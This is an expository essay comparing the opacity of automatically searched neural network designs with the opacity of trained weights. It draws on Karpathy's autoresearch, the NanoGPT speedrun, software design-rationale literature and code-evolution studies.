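# Opacity of AI design processes and opacity of trained weights

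## Designs, weights and the two kinds of opacity

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its *weights*. An automatic process called training starts the weights at more or less random values and adjusts them, one small batch of data at a time, until the network does its task well. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights. Anyone with the file of weights can read every number and still not know why the network gave one answer rather than another.

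Before a network can be trained, somebody must decide how many layers it will have and how they connect, which data it will learn from, what quantity training should reduce (the *loss*), what rule should update the weights after each batch (the *optimizer*), and dozens of smaller settings. Together, these choices are the network's *design*, and the ones that concern training rather than the network's structure are the *training recipe*. For most of the field's history, people chose designs piece by piece, through experiment, theory and a good deal of copying. Automated searches now choose some of them, and since language models learned to write code, an AI agent often does the searching. The result is called an *AI-found design*.

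A search yields a design, training under that design yields weights, and the weights yield behavior. *Weight opacity* is the familiar problem that people can't say how a neural network's weights produce its behavior. When people can't say why a design has the form it has, or why it works, the problem is *design opacity*. It isn't obvious that design opacity adds much to weight opacity. Someone who already can't read a network's weights may not feel much worse off for not knowing why its learning rate (the size of the weight updates in training) has the value it has.

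### How a search arrives at a design

The *search space* is the set of designs that a search can reach. A *proposer* picks a candidate from it. An *evaluator* tests the candidate, usually by training a network with it and scoring the result. A selection rule then decides whether the candidate replaces the best design so far, and the process repeats.

A small public program called autoresearch makes a good specimen, because the whole loop fits in three files. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, released it in March 2026. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives each file a job. One prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must leave it alone. Another contains the entire model, optimizer and training loop, about 630 lines of code, and the agent may change anything in it. The last is a page of plain-English instructions, which the human edits.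 One pass of the loop runs like this:

1. The agent reads the training code and settles on a change, say a different learning rate or an extra layer.
2. It edits the file and starts a training run, which stops after five minutes by the clock whatever the change was.
3. The program measures *validation bits per byte*: on text that the network did not train on, the average number of bits the network needs to encode each byte. Better predictions need fewer bits, so lower is better.
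4. If the score fell, the edit stays and the next pass builds on it. If not, the agent reverts it.

The agent keeps an edited design *d′* over the current design *d* exactly when its score *s* is lower, that is, when *s*(*d′*) < *s*(*d*). This rule doesn't use any reason for the edit, and it uses the weights only to get a score. The search space is everything a coding agent can write into one file, which is too large for anyone to list.

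At this pace an agent runs about twelve experiments an hour. VentureBeat describes an overnight run of 126 experiments that lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a little under 3%. The better-known run lasted two days. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), in *Fortune*, reports that the agent tried 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which also cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. One experiment in 35 succeeded, on code that Karpathy had thought was already well tuned.

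The 11% has a precise meaning. Karpathy (2025), in *nanochat*, the fuller codebase from which autoresearch derives, keeps a leaderboard of "time to GPT-2": how long a machine with eight H100 chips needs to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, on a benchmark score called CORE. The agent's changes took that time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to VentureBeat. During the search the agent had held the time fixed and lowered the bits per byte. The leaderboard holds a target fixed, on another measure, and times the run. So the headline figure is more than the evaluator's own number read back, and it counts as a modest test of *transfer*, meaning whether a gain survives on other data, models or scales. (The two-day run tuned a model with 12 layers, where the published file defaults to 8, so the set-ups probably differed in other ways too.)

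Just before that, people had made a bigger gain by switching to a different training dataset. The switch, on 4 March 2026, cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, according to the *nanochat* leaderboard. In the published version of autoresearch, the agent could not have found this change in any number of five-minute runs, because the data is part of the file it may not edit.

Automated design search is older than language models. Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to choose data, architectures and settings. The loop is much the same, and the main difference is how changes are proposed. Kahn explains that AutoML systems tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas a language model can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to try. Karpathy replied that the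 older neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison". The difference matters for opacity because a language model may state a reason for its edit, while a random mutation has no reason that could be lost. The stated reason may be right, or it may only sound plausible when the change worked by luck.

### Opaque to whom, and about what

The definition of opacity that philosophers cite most often comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, writing in 2009 about computer simulations. Greif quotes it in full in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the parts of it that bear on what the agent can know. It is *essentially* opaque if the agent, given its nature, could never know them all. Greif identifies two ways in which opacity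 is relative to the agent. Individuals differ in what they know and want to find out, and human beings as a group can take in only so much.

How opaque a design is depends on who is looking at it and when. In the two-day run, by VentureBeat's account, the agent caught oversights in attention scaling and regularization that Karpathy had missed. (Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words, and regularization means keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely.) Karpathy could recognize an oversight once the agent had shown him a fix, though he hadn't noticed it a week earlier. A newcomer shown the same fix might see only one more line of arithmetic.

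The weak point in Humphreys's definition is the word "relevant". Beisbart (2021) objects in *Opacity thought through* that nothing about a process is relevant in itself, because relevance depends on the aims of the inquiry. He supports this with a dilemma about how finely to divide a simulation into elements. If the elements are large, such as the solution of the equations at one moment, a scientist can know them well enough and the simulation isn't opaque. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it's doubtful that each one matters.

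The dilemma carries over fairly easily to design search. "The agent tried 700 edits and kept 20" is a complete and easily understood description at one level of detail. At a finer level there are trillions of arithmetic operations, which nobody will ever survey or needs to. A worried engineer wants a description somewhere in between, at a level that depends on the worry. Beisbart's own proposal doesn't use a list of elements. It defines a method as opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This makes opacity a matter of degree, which seems right for designs.

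Philosophers distinguish two kinds of opacity in trained networks. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it can't explain why its inputs lead to its outputs. It is *training-opaque* when they can't explain how the training data gave the weights their values. Size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque. For example, a naive Bayes classifier is a simple statistical model that sorts texts by combining one probability per word. Each probability is a frequency that anyone could recount from the data, but no one can keep in mind how a million of them combine to classify a text. Training-opacity arises because the weights depend on the order of the training data. It is easy to see how a toy network with two weights turns an input into an output, but each weight is the result of perhaps thousands of small updates, and the same data in another order could have produced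 different values.

Inference-opacity is the same as weight opacity. Training-opacity concerns the earlier step from the design to the weights. Neither covers how the design was chosen. An instrument that traced every weight back to the examples that shaped it and forward to the behavior it causes would let its owner understand one network completely. To explain why that network's design beat the neighboring designs, the owner would also need to use the instrument on networks built from those other designs.

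### Four questions about a design

A person can know a lot about one aspect of a design and nothing about another, so it helps to ask how well we understand each one.

It is easy to see what design autoresearch has produced. Karpathy confined the agent to a single file partly so that people could review its edits. But even readable code can differ from what the machine runs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 successive records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. For months of that period, the compiled program silently ignored the window_size setting in the code, which everyone could read. An AI research system called Station found the bug, so in this instance automated search made a human-built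 design less opaque.

To explain how the search found a design, one needs a history of what the proposer tried, in what order, and what failed. Four of the speedrun's records credit an AI agent, each alongside a human. METR notes that outsiders don't know how closely people directed those runs, how many failed attempts came first, or how much computing the agents used. The public record includes only the successes, which limits what anyone can infer from them. A change that worked on the first try is better evidence for the idea behind it than the best of a thousand attempts, which may have succeeded by luck.

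*Why does it work?* This is the hardest of the four questions because the answer has to give a mechanism. Apidog's *Train Your Own ChatGPT*, a software vendor's guide to nanochat, attributes a later leaderboard time of 1.65 hours to further changes from autoresearch. One improved a component that subtracts a signal taken from the network's middle layers, and another improved the way the network mixes in information from the previous token (a token is a word or piece of a word). These descriptions are clear enough to program from, but they don't explain why a network should learn faster when it subtracts part of its own intermediate result. The *nanochat* project doesn't require contributors to fully understand what they submit, but they must declare any part with substantial input from a language model that they did not write or do not fully understand.

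Engineers who don't know the mechanism behind a design can partly make up for it with *ablation*, which means removing or reverting one part of the design and measuring what changes. This shows whether the part helps. Prime Intellect, a company that set AI agents to work on optimizer speedruns, put the winning designs through several rounds of ablation. In one especially thorough round, which also included some retuning, the agent improved its record by about 20 training steps by removing harmful components. Any explanation of why those components made the design succeed would have been false. A search that keeps whatever lowers the score can leave parts that don't help in the winning design.

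A design that wins under particular conditions may stop working under others, and people may not know which conditions it needs. Autoresearch finds the best model for one kind of machine and a five-minute budget, and Karpathy warns that results from different hardware are not comparable. A company called Hyperspace AI ran the same loop with 35 agents on machines of very different power. Its chief executive told VentureBeat that agents on fast chips chose aggressive learning rates, while those on laptops concentrated on how to set the initial weights.

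The larger doubt is whether these gains carry over to frontier models. The speedrun's main track starts from a network of 124 million weights, while frontier models can have more than 100 billion. METR expects some gains to survive that jump and others to vanish. The optimizer Muon, which humans invented early in the contest, has since been used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. To guard against changes that help only at small scale, *nanochat* requires any change to work at every depth of network the code can build. The 20 changes from the two-day run did carry over from 12 layers to a larger model, which is encouraging, but that increase in size is small compared with the increase needed to reach a frontier model.

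People can often answer this last question without answering the third, by testing at more sizes. But tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to try. An engineer who knows the mechanism can predict a failure, and losing that ability is probably the most concrete effect of design opacity.

### "Operational opacity"

The strongest recent statement of the worry is "A narrowing window to understand AI", a June 2026 editorial in *Science* by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL. They wrote that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in "recursive cycles", which can run faster than people can follow and take place in "high-dimensional spaces that resist intuition". TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* describes the resulting *operational opacity*,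 in which people still see the outcomes but the mechanisms behind them become harder to explain.

Horvitz and West want people to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, but they don't demand that anyone understand every parameter or line of code. They think even partial understanding is useful if it helps people catch a risk before it is too deeply embedded to undo. According to TechRadar, they also suggest that AI systems that contribute to their own development should produce explanations and supporting information for humans to examine.

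The argument depends on recursion. After one search, a patient engineer can compare 20 edits and test them one at a time. In a recursive cycle, a model trained under a half-understood design proposes the edits in the next search, and those edits become part of the model that proposes after that. People would then lack the reasons for the design and a good understanding of the judgment that picked it, and each round would add to what they have yet to work out.

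Autoresearch falls some way short of this. Its agent adjusts a different and much smaller model, as Kahn points out, and does not change its own training. Karpathy jokes about the long-term outcome, opening the *autoresearch* page with a mock history in which the code has reached its 10,205th generation and "grown beyond human comprehension". But he is serious about the near term. He expects every frontier laboratory to have swarms of agents tune small models and to try the best ideas on larger ones, with humans contributing "(optionally)" at the edges, and he concedes that the code involved is far more complex than 630 lines. The editorial is therefore best read as a claim about where this work leads, which the small size of the 2026 example does not refute.

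The phrase "high-dimensional spaces that resist intuition" conflates the opacity of designs with the opacity of weights. It is a fair description of billions of weights, but it fits 20 edits to a Python file rather badly, and AI-found designs often come as short, readable code. The two kinds of opacity also need different remedies. Even if an agent explained its edits perfectly, the weights would be no more readable, and a complete account of one network's weights would not show why the agent made an edit.

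### Where the two opacities come apart

Each opacity can occur without the other. For the past decade, the common case has been a design that people could more or less explain and weights that they couldn't read. The reverse is rarer because a network small enough to read is seldom worth a compute-intensive search for its design, and the example below is constructed. "Explained" is meant loosely throughout, since people who choose a design by hand can give their reasons for it, but those reasons are sometimes wrong.

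| | People understand the weights | People do not understand the weights |
|---|---|---|
| People can explain the design | A network with two weights that a student builds by hand and trains with a textbook rule | The nanochat model of 4 March 2026, before the agent's changes: people chose its parts and can give reasons, but nobody can read its behavior off its weights |
| People cannot explain the design | The student's network again, after a search has picked an odd-looking training schedule that works best for no known reason; the finished network is still easy to work through by hand | The nanochat model with the agent's 20 or so changes, so far as nobody has worked out why each one helps |

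## The reasons for a design that a search leaves unrecorded

Suppose an engineer inherits the nanochat model with the agent's 20 changes and has to train it on a chip with half the memory. Some of the changes may have helped only on the old chip, and some may be harmful on the new one. The code shows what each change does, but to decide which ones to keep, the engineer also needs the *design rationale*: the problem each change addresses, the alternatives considered, the evidence for choosing it, its assumptions about the rest of the system, and when to reconsider it.

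Knowing why a part of a design exists becomes useful when something else changes. An engineer can delete a part that works around a fault in last year's hardware once that hardware is gone, but deleting a part that prevents a rare crash would be a mistake. Someone who has only the working code often can't tell which kind of part it is. The cautious choice is to leave everything in, so unexplained parts accumulate.

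### What programmers know that documents leave out

Software engineers met this problem long before anyone automated design. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes the classic case. One group of programmers had written a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and the first group's personal advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure and that ignored built-in facilities the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and found simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years the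 original structure was still visible, but "amorphous additions" had made it ineffective.

Naur concludes that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, which he calls a *theory*. He takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how it relates to the part of the world it deals with and why each piece is the way it is, and can see how best to change it to meet a new demand. Naur says a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, but its death becomes visible when somebody asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently.

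By this standard, a design that random mutation assembled from scratch was never alive, because no team ever held its theory. Autoresearch is a milder case because Karpathy wrote most of what the agent edited. Someone already understood the program, and the agent's edits are more like the second group's proposals. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a given modification in many ways that all produce correct behavior. Some extend the theory naturally and others are patches, and only a person who has the theory can tell them apart. An evaluator in a design search measures only behavior, so it will pass a patch as readily as a natural extension.

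Naur also holds that reviving a dead program from its documents alone is "strictly impossible". That is a strong conclusion to draw from two cases that he saw himself or heard about first-hand. He later softens it a little, saying that revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original. He would rather discard the old program and let the new team solve the problem afresh. This advice transfers badly to automated search, because the new team gains its theory by solving the problem itself. Rerunning a search takes only computing time, but it gives its owners a second design that they understand no better than the first.

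### Writing the reasons down

Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, are more hopeful about documents. They accept that nobody designs software by deriving each step from a statement of requirements. Clients don't know exactly what they want, important facts turn up halfway through, and designers have favorite ideas they want to try. They advise designers to "fake" the ideal process by writing the documents it would have produced and keeping them up to date. Mathematicians do something similar when they publish a polished proof that looks nothing like their first one.

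Parnas and Clements depart from the ideal by recording every alternative they considered and rejected, along with why they considered it and why they rejected it, because a maintainer will have the same questions years later. Where information is missing, they note the gap where the information belongs and treat that part of the design as likely to change. To show that the effort is worthwhile, they cite a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a military aircraft. Years after the software entered service, testers still used the document to choose their tests, and people planning changes used it to describe what had to change and what couldn't. This is one success, and the people who reported it favored the method.

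Parnas and Clements recommend faking the order of events in a design's documentation, but the reasons it gives have to be true. A design found by AI can therefore have a good rationale even if its origin was untidy or automatic, provided that somebody knows the reasons or is willing to find them out.

Other researchers tried to record reasons in a fixed format. In an issue-based information system (IBIS), a designer writes down an issue, the positions that would settle it, and the arguments for and against each. A graphical version, gIBIS, followed, and then QOC (questions, options and criteria). Avgeriou (2017), in slides for a software engineering conference, lists all three as milestones toward viewing software architecture as a set of decisions, in which how the architects reached a solution matters as well as the solution.

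Most reasons still went unrecorded, since writing them down is tedious and a team in a hurry can skip it. Jansen and Bosch (2005), in *Software Architecture as a Set of Architectural Design Decisions*, call the result "knowledge vaporization". Architects' knowledge of their decisions disappears into the architecture, where it is only implicit. They believe this is partly why architectures are complex, expensive to change, and prone to erode as people modify them.

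When a team loses its reasons for a design, a former member may remember them or an old email may turn up. Nobody had a reason for a random mutation, so there is none to recover, and the only way to get one is to run new experiments.

### One learning-rate change, recorded twice

Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* includes a chart that Karpathy posted of his agent's progress. One of its labels is "unembedding LR 0.004→0.008". The unembedding layer is the last layer of a language model and turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The agent doubled this layer's learning rate, the validation score improved, and the change was kept. The table compares what a purely score-driven search would record about such a change with what a careful engineer might have written. The engineer's entries are invented.

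| | A careful engineer's record | A score-driven search's record |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Double the unembedding layer's learning rate, from 0.004 to 0.008 | The new program, and a pointer to its parent, which has 0.004 in the same place |
| Problem | When the five minutes run out, this layer's weights are still moving steadily in one direction, so it seems to learn too slowly | Nothing |
| Alternatives | 0.006 helped less; 0.016 made the loss jump in two runs out of three | Whatever other values the search happened to try, with their scores |
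| Evidence | Lower bits per byte in three runs with different random starts; loss curves attached | One score |
| Assumptions | Five-minute runs, the present batch size and the present vocabulary | Nothing |
| When to revisit | If runs become much longer or the batch size changes | Nothing |

An engineer who has the first record and plans a day-long run will suspect that 0.008 is too high, because the layer now has enough time to train. The second record gives no reason to keep or change the value. A few labels on Karpathy's chart include a word or two of explanation, such as "more steps", and even that is useful. If a change helps by fitting more weight updates into five minutes, its advantage should shrink without that time limit.

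The same point can be put more exactly. Write *e*(*d*) for the design that results from applying an edit *e* to a design *d*. The effect of the edit on the score is

Δ(*e*, *d*) = *s*(*e*(*d*)) − *s*(*d*),

which is negative when the edit helps. A search measures this effect at the design it has reached when it tries the edit. A reason, such as "this layer learns too slowly in short runs", predicts the sign of Δ for many designs that nobody has tried, and an engineer can test the prediction.

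The gap between the measurement and the prediction widens over a chain of edits. The agent tested its fifth successful edit on top of the first four, then added 15 more. Twenty edits that can each be in or out allow 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, and a search that adds them one at a time passes through only 21. The scores from those 21 don't show whether the fifth edit still helps now that the fifteenth is there, so someone has to run an ablation to find out.

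### What a score-only search discards

A training run produces much more information than its final score. The loss may fall smoothly or unevenly, and the *gradients*, which set the direction and size of each correction to the weights, may shrink toward zero or grow extremely large. A search that selects on the score alone uses none of this information. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a research note from Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that evolutionary search, which keeps the ideas that score well and mutates them, treats each idea as a black box, ignoring the training logs, loss curves, gradient sizes and the model's predictions.

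Wen and colleagues give the example of an idea that scores badly because its gradients exploded. An evolutionary search might immediately abandon the whole line of research, while an agent driven by a language model could read the log, find the fault, correct the settings and run the idea again. They drew this lesson from development runs and say they did not validate it at full scale, so it is best treated as the judgment of people who have built such systems. If they are right, the search also leaves a misleading record, because the archive contains a low score for a good idea and anyone who consults it later will take the score as evidence against the idea.

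Autoresearch records more than a purely score-driven search would. Its log has a row for every experiment, with the version of the code, the score, the peak memory, a status (keep, discard or crash) and a short description of what the agent tried. This meets half of Parnas and Clements's policy, because the log includes every rejected alternative. The reason for rejecting them is nearly always the score. Some agents write fuller reasons, but finding out whether those reasons determined their choices takes separate work.

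Language models have not yet done much to supply the reasons that a search leaves unrecorded, at least in the neighboring field of optimization algorithms. According to *From Performance to Understanding* (van Stein, Kononova and Bäck, 2025), a search in that field typically runs each candidate algorithm on a set of test problems and reduces the results to one number, often scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Language models can now write whole algorithms for such a search, but van Stein and colleagues write that these systems rarely reveal why an algorithm works, which of its components matter, or how its design relates to the structure of the problem.

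Researchers had the same complaint about the older architecture searches. In *AutoML*, a survey they later revised, He, Zhao and Chu (2019) found little scientific evidence for why the settings that automated methods discover perform better. Their example is BlockQNN, a search that built networks out of repeated blocks. It was unclear why BlockQNN tended to combine the outputs of blocks by concatenation, which lays two lists of numbers end to end, rather than by addition, which sums them position by position.

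Part of the trouble is that explanations are easy to come up with. Let *a* and *b* be two outputs, and suppose the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. After addition it computes (*a* + *b*)*W*. After concatenation it computes *aW*₁ + *bW*₂, which is equivalent when *W*₁ = *W*₂ but also allows the two matrices to differ. The search may have chosen concatenation because it lets the next layer treat the two outputs differently. But concatenation also gives that layer twice as many weights, and extra weights can raise a network's accuracy wherever they are added. The two explanations lead to different advice. If the gain came from the extra weights, an engineer could switch to addition and widen some other layer without losing accuracy, but this would fail if the gain came from treating the outputs differently.

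He and colleagues note that explanations of such preferences usually come in hindsight and lack rigorous proof. Records of the searches themselves were often incomplete too. Most studies didn't report the *seed*, a number that fixes a run's random choices, although it makes a real difference to the outcome of an architecture search.

### Do good tests make the reasons unnecessary?

One objection is that the missing reasons don't matter as long as the design passes good tests. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the *context of discovery*, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which people check it. If a chemist got a hypothesis from a dream, it would be no worse for that as long as experiments supported it. Parnas and Clements rely on much the same distinction when they observe that readers of a proof want to know whether the theorem is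 true and have little interest in how somebody found it. On this view, the test results justify an AI-found design even though no reasons guided the search.

Reasons are often a poor guide to whether a design will work. Wen and colleagues had a language model generate a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and many that sounded principled turned out not to work. Human designers have the same weakness. Van Stein and colleagues criticize the huge number of nature-inspired optimization algorithms. Each came with an appealing story about why it should work, but researchers often tested them badly, and many can't even compete with random search. An engineer should therefore prefer a well-tested design without reasons to a well-argued design without tests.

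Unlike a proof, a test covers only the cases that somebody ran. Good tests, including ablations, can establish whether a design or one of its parts helps on certain data, at a certain size and on certain hardware. Those results may not hold for an engineer who moves the design to a cheaper chip.

Knowing why a method works can help explain where it fails, as an experiment by Wen and colleagues shows. Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker model. The agents developed their methods on a chat dataset, where the task is to pick the reply that people prefer. The researchers then tested two of the methods on mathematics and coding, where they could retune the settings but not change the methods. One method worked on both, but the other worked on mathematics and failed on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relies heavily on the strong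 model's guesses before any training, and that these guesses are much weaker on code.

The test revealed the failure without the explanation, but the explanation also implies that the method will probably fail wherever the strong model's first guesses are poor. An engineer can check those guesses with little effort before training anything. The explanation came after the fact, like the ones that He and colleagues distrust, but it at least makes a prediction that could turn out false.

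Discovery and justification are also harder to separate when the discovery is a search, because the best of many attempts may have scored well by luck. If 700 edits had no real effect and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still beat the average by about three standard deviations. A test on data that the search never used mostly solves this problem. After such a test, the objection is right that the history no longer matters to whether the design is better, but the history, or some substitute for it, still matters to a person who wants to change the design.

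Van Stein and colleagues propose one such substitute, *explainable benchmarking*. Researchers run many variants of an algorithm on many kinds of problem, then fit a statistical model to the results to estimate how much each component and setting contributes and on which problems. They can then include these findings in the prompts for the next search. This would build part of a rationale after the fact, including some of the assumptions. It needs far more runs than picking the best variant does, and van Stein and colleagues concede that reliable prediction for unseen algorithms and unseen problems is not yet possible.

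### Tricks that people can't explain either

Human designers also adopt things that work for reasons they can't give. A good example is SwiGLU, a component of many large language models. It makes two transformed copies of a layer's input *x*, bends one of them with a smooth curve called Swish, and multiplies the two entry by entry:

SwiGLU(*x*) = Swish(*xW* + *b*) ⊗ (*xV* + *c*), where Swish(*z*) = *z* · sigmoid(*βz*).

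Experiments favor the one-line formula over simpler functions, but Bau Lab's *Benchmarking Algorithmic Enhancements for Large Language Models* notes that no comprehensive theory explains why. Much of the human progress in the NanoGPT speedrun also involved fairly little reflection. One record came from lowering a cap on the network's output scores from 30 to 15. METR classes this change as a shallow contribution, along with upgrading a software library. Shallow and moderate contributions account for roughly 21x of the 31x total speedup.

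People are also worse than machines at recording what failed. Researchers mostly publish their successes, as Wen and colleagues point out, and the 77 speedrun records follow the same pattern. An automated search can log every failed attempt with almost no extra work. If design rationale consisted only of a list of the alternatives tried, automated searches would already document it better than people do.

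The main remaining difference is the track record. Many groups have trained models with SwiGLU, on different data and at different sizes. An engineer who adopts it can't explain why it works but can say where it has worked, which is enough for most purposes. An edit that survived an automated search may have worked only once, in one file on one machine. In the speedrun, every record comes with a description and often a link to the paper behind the idea, so METR could work out where the ideas came from. Techniques that contributors imported directly from outside, which already had some evidence behind them, account for the largest factor of the speedup, 6.7x. Adaptations of existing work account for 3.0x, and ideas that originated in the contest for 1.6x. The three factors multiply to give the total speedup, within rounding.

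An AI-found trick can earn the same standing if people isolate it, name it and try it elsewhere, as they did with the speedrun's Muon optimizer. That takes human attention, and searches produce tricks much faster than the speedrun's contributors, who set three or four records a month. Engineers can tolerate one famous unexplained trick in an otherwise familiar network, but twenty new edits are harder to accept because some may work only in combination with others, and the test on a larger model included all of them at once.

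## Dependence on the search space and the evaluator

An engineer who keeps the agent's 20 edits without knowing the reasons for them is still relying on one claim, that this was the best design the search found. Let *S* be the search space and *ŝ*(*d*) the score that the evaluator measures for a design *d*, with higher scores now counting as better. (For a loss such as bits per byte, put a minus sign in front.) An ideal search returns the winner

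*w* = arg max *ŝ*(*d*), taken over all *d* in *S*,

which is the design in *S* with the highest measured score. A real search tries only part of *S* and returns the best design it tried.

Enlarging *S* or changing the evaluator may make another design win, even though the old winner is unchanged. Whether a design is the "best found" depends on its competitors and the evaluator, much as whether a girl is the tallest in her class depends on who else is in it. The winner's code, its trained weights and even a full account of how those weights work don't include this information.

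How much this matters depends on how easily changing *S* or *ŝ* changes the winner. In the cases researchers have measured, the winner often changes a good deal.

### What a search can reach

The cleanest evidence about search spaces comes from mathematics. In *code evolution*, a language model keeps rewriting programs and a search builds on the versions that score well. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, works this way. Such systems have many moving parts, and Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether the parts help. They set two very simple searches against ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve:

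- *Random sampling* sends a language model the same prompt again and again and keeps the best program.
- *Sequential sampling* asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, adds them and their scores to the next prompt, and goes on like this for ten rounds before starting afresh.

The comparison covered nine problems from the AlphaEvolve work, such as packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and random sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve is expensive to run, so it got only one run per problem, and a second set of runs might have changed these counts a little. The three methods often reached the same or nearly the same result, which would be strange if a cleverer search made most of the difference.

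Gideoni and colleagues suspected that the search space was limiting how well all the methods could do. They tested this on the *uncertainty inequality*, where the task is to find a function that minimizes a product computed from the function and its Fourier transform. AlphaEvolve had used a formulation from earlier human work, in which every candidate is a sum of four fixed terms and the search chooses only their coefficients. With this formulation, AlphaEvolve and all three tested methods improved the old record of 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rescaled the terms to keep the arithmetic stable and allowed eight of them. On the same $20 budget, all three methods now reached 0.3482. This further improvement of 0.0039 was about 20 times the improvement from searching within the old formulation.

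They also ran the test in reverse by shrinking the space on purpose.

| Problem | Narrower space | Result there | Wider space | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | Sums of four terms | 0.3521 | Sums of eight terms | 0.3482 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | No radius above 0.1 | 2.514 | Any radius | About 2.64 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | Functions with 10 steps | 0.3824 | Any number of steps | About 0.381 |

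Three quite different methods agree on 2.514 for the capped circle packing, which is good evidence that no packing with radii of at most 0.1 does better. An engineer who receives only this packing could mistake the agreement for evidence that no packing of any kind does better. Searches that share a space also share its limits, so their agreement can't reveal those limits. The engineer might notice here that suspiciously many circles have a radius of exactly 0.1, but a neural network design will rarely show the limits of its search space so plainly.

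These are mathematical objects, and network designs may behave differently. On the nanochat leaderboard, the nearest comparison so far, people gained more by switching datasets than the agent gained with its edits. The agent could not change the dataset.

Gideoni and colleagues point out that people typically choose the search space, the domain knowledge in the prompt and the evaluation method, and then hold them fixed. Part of a design's rationale can therefore be documented. Even if nobody knows why a search produced one design rather than another, whoever decided what the search could include can record that decision.

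### Search spaces that nobody wrote down

Early architecture searches such as BlockQNN chose from a fixed list of options, so anyone who read the list could tell which networks the search could never produce. When a language model proposes the designs, the search space *S* nominally contains every program that fits in the file, but in practice the model proposes some designs often and others almost never.

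Suppose each proposal has a probability *p* of being a particular kind of design. The chance that at least one of *n* proposals is of that kind is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If *p* is one in 100,000 and the search makes 700 proposals, the chance is about 0.7%. The search space includes such a design, but the search is very unlikely to propose it. Nobody can list the designs that are this unlikely, because *p* depends on what the model learned in training, the wording of the prompt and the results the model has received so far.

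The wording of a prompt can matter a lot. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as putting larger circles near the center and using a particular family of optimization routines. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in three out of three runs with the hints, but in only one out of three with a bare statement of the problem. Six runs are too few to measure the effect well. Gideoni and colleagues also found that the same hints made both simple searches slightly worse. They suspect that whoever wrote the prompt had watched ShinkaEvolve's mistakes and added advice against them, which would be of little use to a method that makes different mistakes.

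A larger experiment shows the same narrowing. Wen and colleagues ran their search for ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels with nine agents, each a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, could read the others' findings on a shared forum, and could send its predictions to a server that returned a score. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

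PGR = (*a*(method) − *a*(weak)) / (*a*(true) − *a*(weak)),

where *a*(weak) is the accuracy of the weak teacher, *a*(true) is the accuracy of the strong model after training on true labels, and *a*(method) is its accuracy after training by the agent's method. A PGR of 0 means no improvement on the teacher, and 1 means that the method did as well as true labels would have.

In one condition, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague research direction. One might be told to try tools for looking inside the model, another to think about reweighting the data. In the other condition, the agents had no directions and soon converged on a few families of method, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The agents with directions reached a PGR of 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that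 those without directions reached almost three times the human score of 0.23, which puts them below 0.7. Both conditions had the same permissions and tools, so the vague directions had changed which part of the space the agents searched.

A human designer's habits limit a search in much the same way. But a team can ask a colleague why nobody tried a certain kind of optimizer, and may learn that it failed badly two years ago. If a language model never proposed that kind of optimizer, the search log has no entry about it.

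### Luck in the score

Even with the search space settled, the winner depends on how the evaluator measures. Train the same network design twice with different random seeds and the two scores will differ. Write the measured score as

*ŝ*(*d*) = *q*(*d*) + *ε*,

where *q*(*d*) is the design's real quality and *ε* is noise with standard deviation *σ*. Take again the case of 700 edits with no real effect, so that *q* is the same for all of them and only the noise differs. If the noise follows the normal curve, a given score has about one chance in 1,000 of landing more than 3.1*σ* above the average. With 700 scores, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about a half. The expected lead of the best score over the average is also about 3.1*σ*.

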